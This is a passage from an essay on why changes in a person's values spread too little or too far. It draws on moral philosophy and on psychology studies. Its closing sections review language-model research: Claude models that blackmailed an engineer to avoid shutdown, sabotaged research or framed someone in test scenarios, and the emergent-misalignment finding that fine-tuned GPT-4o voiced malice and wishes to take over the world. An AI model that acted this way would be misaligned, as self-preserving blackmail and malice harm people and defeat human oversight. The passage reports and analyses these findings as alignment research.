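R stands for what Väyrynen calls the designated relation, which is whatever relation explains why F counts toward M. M can be overall wrongness or *pro tanto* wrongness, which means wrongness as far as this feature goes. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, he later renames R the "designated normative basis", because what an act has is strictly a property, such as being a lie to someone who is owed the truth, rather than a relation. In both versions, F is a reason exactly when R is present, and when F is not a reason, the absence of R explains why.

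To test the formula on the adviser, let F be the feature her reason cites and M be pro tanto wrongness. Her reason suggests that R is something like overriding a person's authority over their own life. The broker's false claim about the fund overrides the investor's authority, and the dealer's claim about the car overrides the buyer's. The cheerful answer doesn't override the patient's authority, because she was exercising it when she asked for that answer. The lie to the injured man overrides his authority, so it is pro tanto wrong, even though it is right overall.

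The formula also deals with disablers that fail. If the patient's family had pressured her into asking for cheerful answers, the request would not have been her own decision, and the lie would be pro tanto wrong. A list with only the exception "unless the patient has waived the information" would get this case wrong. The same objection applies to a principle Väyrynen takes from the philosopher Brad Hooker, that lying always counts against an act except perhaps when people have agreed to try to deceive each other, as in games of bluff. Even if the principle is true, it doesn't explain why such an agreement matters.

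The choice of R can change the reach considerably. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen compares two simple theories of why lying is wrong. On one, lies undermine useful practices such as trusting what people say. On the other, the person who hears the lie is owed the truth. The adviser's reason could have either sort of basis:

| Case | R is overriding a person's authority over their own life | R is weakening trust in what people say |
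|---|---|---|
| The broker calls a risky fund safe | Something counts against it | Something counts against it |
| The patient asked for a cheerful answer | Nothing counts against it | Something may, if other patients hear of it and lose trust |
| A false reassurance that nobody will ever discover | Something counts against it | Little or nothing counts against it |
| A bluff at poker | Nothing counts against it | Nothing counts against it, unless it damages trust outside the game |

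Two advisers could both stop lying to patients and say it is because patients need true information, but disagree about whether a lie that nobody will discover is acceptable. To learn how far the change should spread, an observer has to ask each adviser why that need matters.

Dancy also objects that if the force of a reason depends on context, it would be a "cosmic accident" for any set of principles to capture how reasons behave. Väyrynen replies that the basis is needed even in a single case. If the lie to the patient is wrong because it overrides her authority over her own life, the same feature must count wherever that relation holds. A particularist can still resist this step, since Dancy also holds that the explanation of a particular moral truth need not generalize. But this is hard to maintain for someone who has just offered the explanation as her reason. She would have to say that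 overriding the patient's authority makes the lie wrong and that overriding the investor's might not, without being able to point to a difference between the two cases.

A more practical weakness is that the formula doesn't specify R. Väyrynen intends it to be neutral between moral theories, so it can't prevent an adviser from choosing an R that happens to be missing in finance. A reason may also have several bases. Killing might be wrong in some cases because it frustrates the victim's interests and in others because it violates her dignity. Väyrynen suggests that there would then be two principles with different scopes, or that only one of these is the basis and the other strengthens the reason. Both suggestions are coherent, but each extra basis makes it easier to explain away an awkward case.

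The particularist is therefore right that nobody can tell from the adviser's stated reason alone how far it applies. An observer who also knows the basis for that reason can tell much more accurately, though hard cases will still require judgment. If a patient asked for cheerful answers while heavily sedated, for example, the adviser has to decide whether the request was really an exercise of the patient's authority, which can't be determined from the formula.

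### Default reasons

Someone who has never thought about why lying is wrong may still feel entitled to assume that there is something wrong with a lie until she learns otherwise. Some particularists try to explain this with *default reasons*, which are considerations that count as reasons unless something prevents it. Pain is a common example. A bad pain may need no explanation for its badness, but if a pain is not bad, something must explain why. Väyrynen contrasts pain with the colour of someone's shoelaces. Wearing red ones may be bad if they signal an accomplice in a crime, but then something has to explain why the colour matters.

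Cullity has a similar notion of a *presumptive* reason. He holds that good people recognise such reasons in things like lies, promises and other people's needs, and that these really are reasons in most circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold instead that lying is wrong under certain privileged conditions, and that a game in which deception is part of the fun departs from those conditions.

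In *Particularism and Default Reasons*, Väyrynen argues that being a reason by default does not imply being a reason in most cases, or even normally. He compares moral claims to general claims about animals. The claim that turtles live to a great age is true even though most die in infancy as they rush to the sea. He then imagines a "Nasty World" in which people are so deceitful that they normally obtain promises by manipulation. A promise there would still be a reason unless something disabled it, but something usually would, so nobody could safely presume that a given promise was binding.

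The same point applies to predictions about the adviser. She can presume that her reason counts in her next consultation, because patients probably don't often ask for cheerful lies. The same presumption would almost always be wrong at a poker table, where nearly all the players have agreed to bluffing. She can't learn how common disablers are by thinking harder about her reason, because that depends on facts about medicine or poker.

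Dancy's default is stronger: some considerations are already "switched on" as reasons, and other facts can only switch them off. Väyrynen objects that a reason also depends on its basis. If people had evolved to detect lies so well that lies never deceived anyone, there might be nothing wrong with lying to begin with. He thinks "defeasible reason" is a less misleading name.

Defaults may still help decide when a person owes others the kind of reply Schauer describes. Where disablers are rare, someone who exempts a case from her own reason should be able to name the disabler.

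### When the verdict seems wrong

Sometimes a person can find no disabler, but the verdict still seems plainly wrong. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia asks the adviser every morning where her husband is, so she can decide whether to wait for him before having lunch. He died years ago. The adviser's reason seems to favour telling her, but she would then learn of his death every day as if for the first time.

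The adviser should first consider whether the woman's grief simply outweighs the reason. If it does, the reason can stay as it is, and she can say that he is out for the morning while regretting that she has to. But she may think that there is nothing at all wrong with this answer. She then has three options:

- She can accept what her reason implies, and conclude that the answer is at least pro tanto wrong.
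- She can restrict the reason to people who are able to retain and use what they hear.
- She can give the reason up, and find another explanation of why she should be honest with her other patients.

The best-known method for choosing between such options is *reflective equilibrium*, which Nelson Goodman described in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his view, we justify a logical rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept, and we justify an inference by showing that it agrees with the rules. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we cannot bring ourselves to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

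John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it to assess principles of justice. He gave weight only to *considered* judgments, which people make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer. He treated some, such as the judgment that religious intolerance is unjust, as provisional fixed points that any principle should fit, though he thought people could revise even these. In what philosophers later called *wide* reflective equilibrium, a person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

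The method supports different options in different cases. Suppose the adviser condemns brokers who mislead their clients but hesitates over one who is her brother. Her hesitation is not a considered judgment, because she has a personal stake, so she should accept what her reason implies. But she has nothing to gain from her judgment about the woman with dementia, and it survives calm reflection, so it counts against the unrestricted reason. She could keep both the judgment and the reason by restricting the reason slightly.

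Giving up the reason makes more sense when it fails repeatedly. Suppose the adviser had originally said that people are always better off knowing the truth. That reason would favour forcing a prognosis on a patient who has declined it, and telling a widow exactly how long her husband suffered. The adviser could add an exception for each case. But the truth would not help anyone make a decision in either case, which suggests the better reason she now holds.

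Reflective equilibrium doesn't say how much confidence each judgment deserves, so two careful people may resolve the same conflict differently. Richard Brandt complained in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that the method may do no more than rearrange a person's prejudices. Requiring considered judgments reduces this danger but can't remove it, since people can be calm and disinterested about a prejudice too.

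The method starts from a conflict between a principle and a judgment about a case, but people can also notice a conflict between their judgments about two cases. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this *moral consistency reasoning* in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012). A person notices that she has responded differently to two cases that seem morally alike. She then has to change one of her responses or find a morally relevant difference, and she can do either without formulating a principle. The conflict may involve emotions as well as beliefs. Campbell and Kumar argue that this sort of reasoning connects deliberate thought with quick emotional responses, which would help to explain how an argument can change what a person feels. Peter Singer's argument about famine relief is an example. Most people would ruin their clothes to rescue a drowning child, and Singer asks why they don't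 feel obliged to give about what the clothes cost to save a child far away.

A colleague could do the same with the adviser by asking her why the car dealer makes her angry and the broker doesn't. If she finds no difference, she may become angry with the broker too. Her change of values would then have spread to a new case without anyone mentioning a general reason. But she could also become consistent by no longer being angry with the dealer, so she still has to consider which response she has better grounds to trust.

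### How to recognise an ad hoc exception

Restricting a reason allows a person to keep both the reason and the verdict she prefers, so it is easy to abuse. A useful test, similar to the one Hare applied to B's debts, is to ask whether the proposed difference matters in other cases too:

1. Describe the difference in general terms, without mentioning the verdict it is meant to protect.
2. Find other cases in which the difference is present, preferably ones in which the person has nothing at stake.
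3. Check whether she lets it limit her reason there as well, and whether the basis of the reason explains why it should.

For the woman with dementia, the proposed difference is that she can't retain or use the information. The same is true of a patient waking from an anaesthetic who will forget the answer to a question within a minute, and the adviser would probably say that little or nothing counts against a soothing answer there too. The basis of the reason against deception helps to explain this, because true information supports a person's authority over their own life only if they can use it. A patient in the early stages of dementia can often still make plans, so the exception doesn't cover him. The adviser then has the usual reason not to deceive him, which is an implication she may not have wanted.

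Now suppose she excuses the broker because everyone expects some exaggeration in his business. That reason would also excuse a doctor in a hospital where everyone expects false reassurance. The adviser herself may once have worked in such a place, and she now thinks that what she did there was wrong. She can't excuse the broker this way without undermining the judgment that led her to change her mind. The broker's case would be different if investors saw through the exaggeration and ignored it, as poker players do with a bluff. Whether they do is a question of fact, and anyone who bought the fund because the broker called it safe did not.

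Holton needs a similar restriction for his own theory. In his view, moral principles contain a hidden clause, "That's it", which means that no more specific principle overrides them given the facts. But someone could add an irrelevant condition, such as "and grass is green", to a true principle and present the result as a more specific principle that overrides others. Holton answers that a moral principle with an unnecessary clause added is no longer a moral principle, though he admits that the details are not obvious. One way to test whether a clause is unnecessary is to ask whether it ever changes a judgment in other cases.

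As in Bennett's example of skin colour, a person may sincerely and consistently apply a bad exception. Someone who believes that women should not manage money may excuse any lie told to a woman about it. If the basis for objecting to such lies is a person's authority over their own life, the last part of the test counts against him, because being a woman doesn't reduce that authority. But he may deny that women have it.

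Particularists worry, conversely, that the test will reject good exceptions. If Dancy is right, a difference can matter in one case without mattering in any other. The adviser might find, for example, that memory loss alone doesn't always excuse a lie, and say that it does so only when the truth would bring fresh grief every day. That is a reasonable reply, but she can test this combination too, by asking what she would say to a man with dementia who keeps asking about a brother who has died. If she can't think of another case, even an imaginary one, in which her difference would matter, and can't say why it matters in this one, an observer has no good way to tell her exception from an excuse.

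## When a change spreads too little

The adviser stopped misleading patients a year ago, and says she did so because people need true information to decide about their own lives. But she still sees nothing wrong with the broker's sales talk. There are at least four possible explanations:

1. She never accepted a reason. Her hospital told her to stop promising that treatments nearly always work, and she got into the habit of not doing it.
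2. She accepted a reason, but not the one she gives. Her *operative reason*, the consideration that in fact produces her judgments, is a fear that patients will sue her.
3. She accepted the reason she gives, but it doesn't occur to her when she thinks about money.
4. The broker's case really is different. His clients are professional traders who check every figure themselves and ignore his sales talk.

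If the clients are traders, her change of values has spread to every case her reason covers, and an observer who expected it to spread further was mistaken about the facts. The other explanations all involve a fault, though not always the same one. For example, an adviser who fears being sued may apply that fear consistently, so her mistake is in how she explains her own motives.

An observer can often tell the explanations apart by asking her about other cases:

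| Why she excuses the broker | A lie to a patient that nobody could ever discover | The broker again, just after a reminder of the reason she gives | The same sales talk to a pensioner who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learned only a habit | She objects if the lie resembles those she learned to avoid | No objection | No objection |
| She fears being sued | No objection | No objection | No objection |
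| Her reason doesn't occur to her outside medicine | She objects | She objects | No objection until someone reminds her |
| The broker's clients are traders | She objects | No objection, and she can say why | She objects |

The reminder is the easiest of these tests to misread, because she may agree with whoever is asking. To check for this, the observer could also remind her of her reason before asking about a bluff at poker. If she now condemns the bluff too, she is probably trying to please. The reminder might also persuade her of a reason she didn't have before. More than one explanation can be true, since a person may stop lying out of fear and later accept a better reason.

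### Reasons that don't come to mind

Someone can have a reason and fail to use it, just as people often fail to use their ordinary beliefs. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) describes a friend of Egan's who was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house. Egan calls this a failure to bring a belief to bear, as opposed to ignorance.

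Philosophers often describe a person's beliefs as a single map that guides everything she does. Egan argues that an atlas is a better comparison, because people use different pages for different tasks. The pages, or *fragments*, may contradict each other, and new information may reach some but not others.

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) proposes describing a person with an "access table", which lists the information she can immediately use in each kind of situation. In one example, Jack can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives there. Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers know how to spell "dreamt", yet they have to search for the answer. On Elga and Rayo's account, someone who finds it has gained access to information she already knew, for a purpose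 it hadn't served before.

These philosophers are writing about beliefs and information, but accepting a reason involves at least a belief about what counts against what. AGM, the theory of belief revision, treats everything the adviser believes as one set, K. Suppose instead that she uses one set, K₁, in the clinic and another, K₂, when she thinks about money. She accepts p, the belief that states her general reason, but adds it only to K₁:

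K₁ becomes K₁ * p, and K₂ stays the same

To reach a judgment about the broker, she needs both p and the belief that his clients depend on him for the truth. But p is only in K₁ * p, and the belief about his clients is only in K₂. The judgment will be missing from both sets even if each is consistent and contains all its own consequences. If someone gets her to consider the two beliefs together, she can draw the conclusion immediately.

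This explanation is easy to abuse. Egan recognises, as do Elga and Rayo, that a theorist who can divide a mind into any number of fragments can account for any behaviour. Someone could say, for example, that the adviser has one fragment for brokers in general and another for brokers who are related to her. Elga and Rayo want the situations in an access table to be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of the person. An observer who blames fragmentation should therefore be able to say in advance where the adviser will overlook her reason, and what would remind her of it.

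Egan also doubts that a fragmented mind is always worse than a unified one. A person who sometimes forms beliefs unreliably may do well to keep those beliefs separate from the rest of her thinking. Not thinking about the streets of New Brunswick while driving around Baltimore also saves effort. The adviser could have a similar excuse in the first few weeks. If a clever argument has just changed her mind, she might sensibly rely on it only in medicine, where she can recognise a bad result, before she starts criticising brokers. The excuse is weaker once she has relied on the argument for a year with good results.

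### Persuasion on one issue

Political scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s. Philip Converse distinguished *static constraint*, which is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, from *dynamic constraint*, which is whether a change in one opinion leads the person to change related ones. Most later research measured only static constraint. Coppock and Green tested dynamic constraint with experiments in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022).

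In their largest experiment, Coppock and Green had participants read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian policies on rail and other transport spending, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the regulation of Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic. The participants were 3,001 workers on the website Mechanical Turk, 2,524 people from the survey company Lucid, and an "elite" sample of 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals.

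The articles persuaded readers on their own topics, with an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk, about 0.25 on Lucid and 0.22 among the elites. On the other three topics, the corresponding averages were 0.004, −0.02 and 0.01. Nine of the 144 effects on other topics were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Opinions on the other topics did not catch up over the following month either. Coppock and Green (2022) put the average spillover at 1.4% of the direct effect. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects this to −1.7%, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

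This is strong evidence that the changes were narrow, but much weaker evidence that they were *too* narrow. All four articles criticised government waste or interference in markets, so a reader could have drawn a general lesson from any of them. But each also made specific points, such as how long veterans were waiting to see a doctor, and a reader who concluded only that veterans' hospitals are badly run would have no obvious reason to favour a flat tax.

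The elites had more consistent opinions to begin with. Their answers on different topics had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.06 in the Mechanical Turk sample and zero in the Lucid sample. But changing one of their opinions had no more effect on their other opinions than it did in those samples. Holding consistent views therefore does not show that a person arrived at some of them by reasoning from the others.

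A second experiment used more closely related questions. Coppock and Green asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question mentioned employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This phrase raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a replication with 2,954 people. It did not make participants more willing to excuse local officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. In the replication, they became slightly less willing. Their views on banning same-sex marriage and on school prayer didn't change significantly.

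Here the same consideration, respect for religious conviction, is clearly relevant to the official too. But an official acts for the state, which might cancel that reason or provide others that outweigh it. The two halves of the sample also answered different questions, one about all employers and the other about religious ones, so a person can answer them differently without having changed her mind.

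Coppock and Green also repeated an earlier experiment in which a graph made the growth of income inequality look either large or small. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased was higher with the dramatic version, by 26 percentage points in the original data and 23 in the replication. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by only 0.18 and 0.07 standard deviations, and neither fall was statistically significant. Again, participants may have failed to draw a conclusion, or some may have thought that growing inequality isn't unfair.

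A small additional test gives the most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. Some participants said they wanted a smaller government but more spending on education, or the reverse. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to a random half of this group and then asked about five other kinds of spending, including defence and foreign aid. Among those who preferred small government, the reminder reduced support for spending by 0.17 points in the first sample and 0.15 in the second, on a scale from −1 (cut everything) to 1 (increase everything). The effect on supporters of large government was too uncertain to interpret.

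These participants applied their general view to kinds of spending that the reminder hadn't mentioned, as one would expect if they held the view but weren't using it. They may also have wanted to avoid being caught in another inconsistency. Coppock and Green suspect that social pressure explains why politicians are so consistent, since colleagues and commentators scold them when they aren't. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) gives this idea some support. It found that reminding people of ideological norms made their answers more ideological. It also found that a good number of people with ideologically inconsistent preferences hold them knowingly. Someone who wants a small government with good schools may have thought carefully about the exception, and a reminder could push her into abandoning it.

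An observer who relies on standard political categories can also be wrong about which opinions a person connects. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the psychologist Mark Brandt discussed his finding that opinions that go together in society don't necessarily fit together the same way in people's heads. The connections people make themselves are better at predicting which opinions will change together.

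Persuasion does sometimes spread. Coppock and Green cite an earlier experiment in which doorstep conversations with voters about transgender rights also changed their opinions about gay rights. Their own experiments show only that a short article or a reworded question rarely makes people carry a reason from one issue to another.

### Opinions about meat and purchases of it

A person's values can also change without their behaviour changing. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied 1,143 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article arguing that enjoying meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video about it. The others had a similar class about giving to charity. The researchers disagreed about the likely result,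 and Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect on purchases.

Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat classes agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the comparison group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff that excludes most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the meat classes and stayed at 52% in the comparison group. The decline came from many students buying a little less meat, and hardly anyone became a vegetarian.

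Opinions and purchases both changed, but they were only weakly related. Students' agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at only −0.13 with the share of their later purchases that contained meat. Even their stated plans to choose other food correlated at only −0.22. The receipts covered only some of what students ate, which probably weakened both correlations.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) found much the same pattern in a later study of 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42%. Students who agreed still bought meat in 35% of those purchases, compared with 50% for students who didn't.

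All four explanations could account for part of this gap:

- Some students may have learned what answer a philosophy class expects. The researchers made the questionnaire anonymous to discourage this, but doubt that they eliminated it.
- For others, the operative reason may have been disgust. Half of the classes in the later study began with a film that included footage from factory farms. Opinions changed about as much with the film as without it, but meat fell from 51% to 37% of larger purchases in the film group and only from 50% to 47% in the other. The samples were small, so the difference is suggestive at best.
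- Some may have had the reason in mind when they answered the questionnaire and not when they were queuing for lunch. Egan describes a similar split in a chess player who plays shrewdly while sincerely giving his friends terrible advice.
- Some of the meat may not have come from factory farms. Lamb usually doesn't, and American cattle spend part of their lives on grass.

A student can also accept a reason to change her lunch, think of it as she orders, and still buy the same lunch because of hunger, price or habit. Her judgment has changed as it should, but an observer who counts only purchases would confuse her with a student who was never convinced.

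Students may have changed what they bought without changing their opinions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that a student who already disapproved of factory farming might have made a definite plan to order something else. Neither study asked about eggs, leather or experiments on animals, so they can't show whether students extended the argument to other ways of using animals. The students in the charity lesson read an argument against spending money on luxuries, but they were less inclined to avoid luxuries than the students who had studied meat, which suggests that a class may not accept the reason it hears.

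### Edited facts

It is often unclear whether a narrow change in a person's values is a mistake, because the related cases may really differ. This is less of a problem when editing the facts stored in a language model, because it is clear what else should change if, for example, an edit moves Rome to France.

Cohen and colleagues found that methods for editing a model's weights often missed the consequences of a new fact. Leaving the weights alone and stating the fact in the prompt worked better. The model could then often work out consequences that it missed when the fact was only in its weights, much as a reminder helps a person. But the edited models may also have learned little more than a new way to finish a particular sentence.

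Researchers have not yet solved the problem, since the edits that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed to carry over to many related facts. The tests used an older model, so newer models may do better.

### Refusals and reasons in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's study of training with and without ethical reasoning, is the closest parallel for values. It concerns a problem in the company's Claude 4 language models, which sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents with a goal and tools such as email. In one scenario, a model blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down.

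Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. When the models had to act on their own, they seem to have fallen back on what they had learned about AI systems from pre-training, including a good deal of science fiction. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations reduced misconduct, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. This looks like fragmentation, since the models' good behaviour depended on morally irrelevant features of the situation.

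To fix the problem, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. They then tried several other sets of examples, and measured the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens, the usual measure of the amount of training text, are words or pieces of words:

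| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The advice, without revising the users' questions | 2% |
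| The advice, without the final revision of the answers | 19% |

To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples, such as to be honest about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. In one example, the assistant notes that altering performance data would falsify records, and decides to object openly to the unfair comparison instead. Training on plain refusals improved behavior only slightly, even though the test scenarios were very similar to the training ones. If the model had learned the reason for refusing, the improvement should have been larger, so it more likely learned just the response.

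In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Claude only gives advice. These examples look little like a scenario in which Claude itself controls an email account, but many of the same reasons apply. Training on them reduced misconduct as much as training on a set of lookalike scenarios 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the lookalike scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

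The last two rows come from *ablations*, which are experiments that leave out one step to see how much it matters. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a dilemma, revised it, drafted an answer and rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Leaving out the revision of the dilemma made no clear difference. Leaving out the rewriting of the answer removed nearly all the benefit, so dilemmas alone teach a model very little. The first drafts had also come from a model instructed to follow the constitution, which suggests that general instructions to act on good values weren't enough either.

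As with the refusals, the rewritten answers may have differed in more than their reasons. They may also have been kinder or more detailed, or recommended something different. A stricter test would change only the reasons and keep the recommendation, length and tone the same. It could compare answers that give reasons about the people affected with answers that cite company policy. Model spec midtraining, in which a model reads about its principles before fine-tuning, makes this kind of comparison easier.

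Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to do better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had absorbed some of the constitution rather than just reciting it. In a further experiment, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the tests cover a limited range of situations, mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why several of the methods work.

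The study also does not show that the reasons a model gives are the ones that guide its conduct. The "reasoning" in these examples is the explanation that Claude presents to the user, and training on good explanations should make a model better at producing them, whatever guides its conduct. After the training on advice, one model considered blackmail and rejected it, remarking that an AI that would blackmail people to avoid being shut down is exactly the kind that should be shut down. The reason is good and the decision is right, but showing that the reason led to the decision would require separate tests of the model's self-explanations.

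In the study, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Examples of good answers didn't close this gap, and it remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn which reasons Claude is supposed to have without fully adopting them as its own.

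## When a change spreads too far

Some changes go further than the reason for them, as when the adviser gives up false reassurance and then also condemns novels and poker. Along with the reason, she may have acquired a general dislike of falsehood and concealment that leads her to judgments the reason doesn't support.

Language models can go wrong in a similar way, with more alarming results.

### The insecure-code experiment

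The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported in their February 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They removed comments from the code and checked variable names so that nothing in the examples referred openly to security.

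The model learned to write insecure code. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. When the researchers asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

Most of the model's answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the headline rate of 20% comes from eight questions Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions Betley's team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

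Betley and colleagues used several comparisons to find the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security.
- A "jailbroken" model, which the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved quite differently. It would help a user do harm, but it rarely volunteered malice in reply to an innocent question.
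- Models trained on sequences of numbers with sinister associations did become misaligned, while models trained on ordinary numbers did not.

The comparison with requested code is the most informative because only the requests differed, not the assistant's responses. Betley and colleagues conclude that the training data must "latently encode malicious intent". A person who secretly puts security flaws into a stranger's program probably wishes the stranger harm or doesn't care about him, and either attitude would affect how she treats people in other situations. A teacher can write the same code for a class without having either attitude.

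The referees of the *Nature* version, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), disagreed about this comparison. One took it as evidence that fine-tuning strengthens whatever motive would have led a model to produce the examples. Another thought that the mention of a class might just be a strong cue, and that the model could have learned to write insecure code whenever it sees that cue without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues replied that other researchers had since found the effect with bad advice on many subjects, as well as signs of malicious characters inside the models. These findings make the first reading more plausible, but a cue could still explain why training on the requested code did not cause broader misalignment.

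Even if the examples suggest a motive, the misaligned models don't seem to follow it consistently. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and see no goal behind it. In one test, it made no important difference whether the prompt offered the models points or threatened to take them away. Emergent misalignment looks like drift, because the training gave the models no reason to wish anyone harm and their answers don't fit together as though the models had one.

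### Characters from the training text

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why the change is so broad. The OpenAI researchers created sets of correct and incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

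To see what had changed inside the models, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They recorded which of about 2.1 million features were active before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
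2. They artificially strengthened each of these features in the original GPT-4o to see whether it would start giving malicious answers.
3. They weakened the features in the misaligned models to see whether the malicious answers would stop.
4. They read the passages that activated the ten most influential features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

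Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pre-training, and that training it to give bad advice can strengthen a character who would give such advice. The model then starts to do the many other things that character does. After reinforcement learning rewarded them for insecure code, some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

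If this is right, a change can spread because certain traits often occur together in the training text. Sometimes a reason also connects the traits. An honest character in a novel may tell the truth both in court and to her business partners because she thinks people are entitled to it. But no such reason connects giving bad advice about brakes with being fond of bank robbery, though a cartoon villain might do both. A change that spreads through a character will probably reach many of the cases that a reason covers, and some that it doesn't.

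*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the persona account may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic". This seems too sceptical about the steering tests, in which Wang and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by changing the feature. But those tests don't show that the feature represents a character rather than a looser tendency toward nasty language.

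Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted to chemistry questions online. The most down-voted answers made the models broadly misaligned, but so did the most up-voted ones, to a lesser degree. The second result is hard to explain by malicious intent in the data, since good chemistry answers contain no obvious malice. Some of the misalignment may occur because a model loses part of its earlier safety training whenever it learns something sufficiently different. That would still be drift, but it would not require malice in the data.

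The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a model that insecure code had misaligned on 120 examples of secure code, and almost all the misalignment disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But ease of removal doesn't tell us much about whether a reason supports a value, because a few thousand examples of bad code also undid the original model's good behaviour. The reversal is therefore only weak evidence that the malicious answers never rested on a settled principle.

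### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In one model's completions, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but hunted the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code instead.

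Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, so Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned only if training on insecure code did significantly more damage than training on secure code. GPT-4o met this standard. Two very large open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, met it in both of their training runs, and three other open models met it in one of two runs.

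Stopping the training earlier would often have prevented the problem. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, the model learned at least 90% of the task before it became misaligned. In the other two, the researchers would have had to stop when it had learned 75% and 87% of the task.

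This suggests that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. But a person may take a long time to notice what else her reason for a change applies to, so a change that spreads late isn't always a sign of drift.

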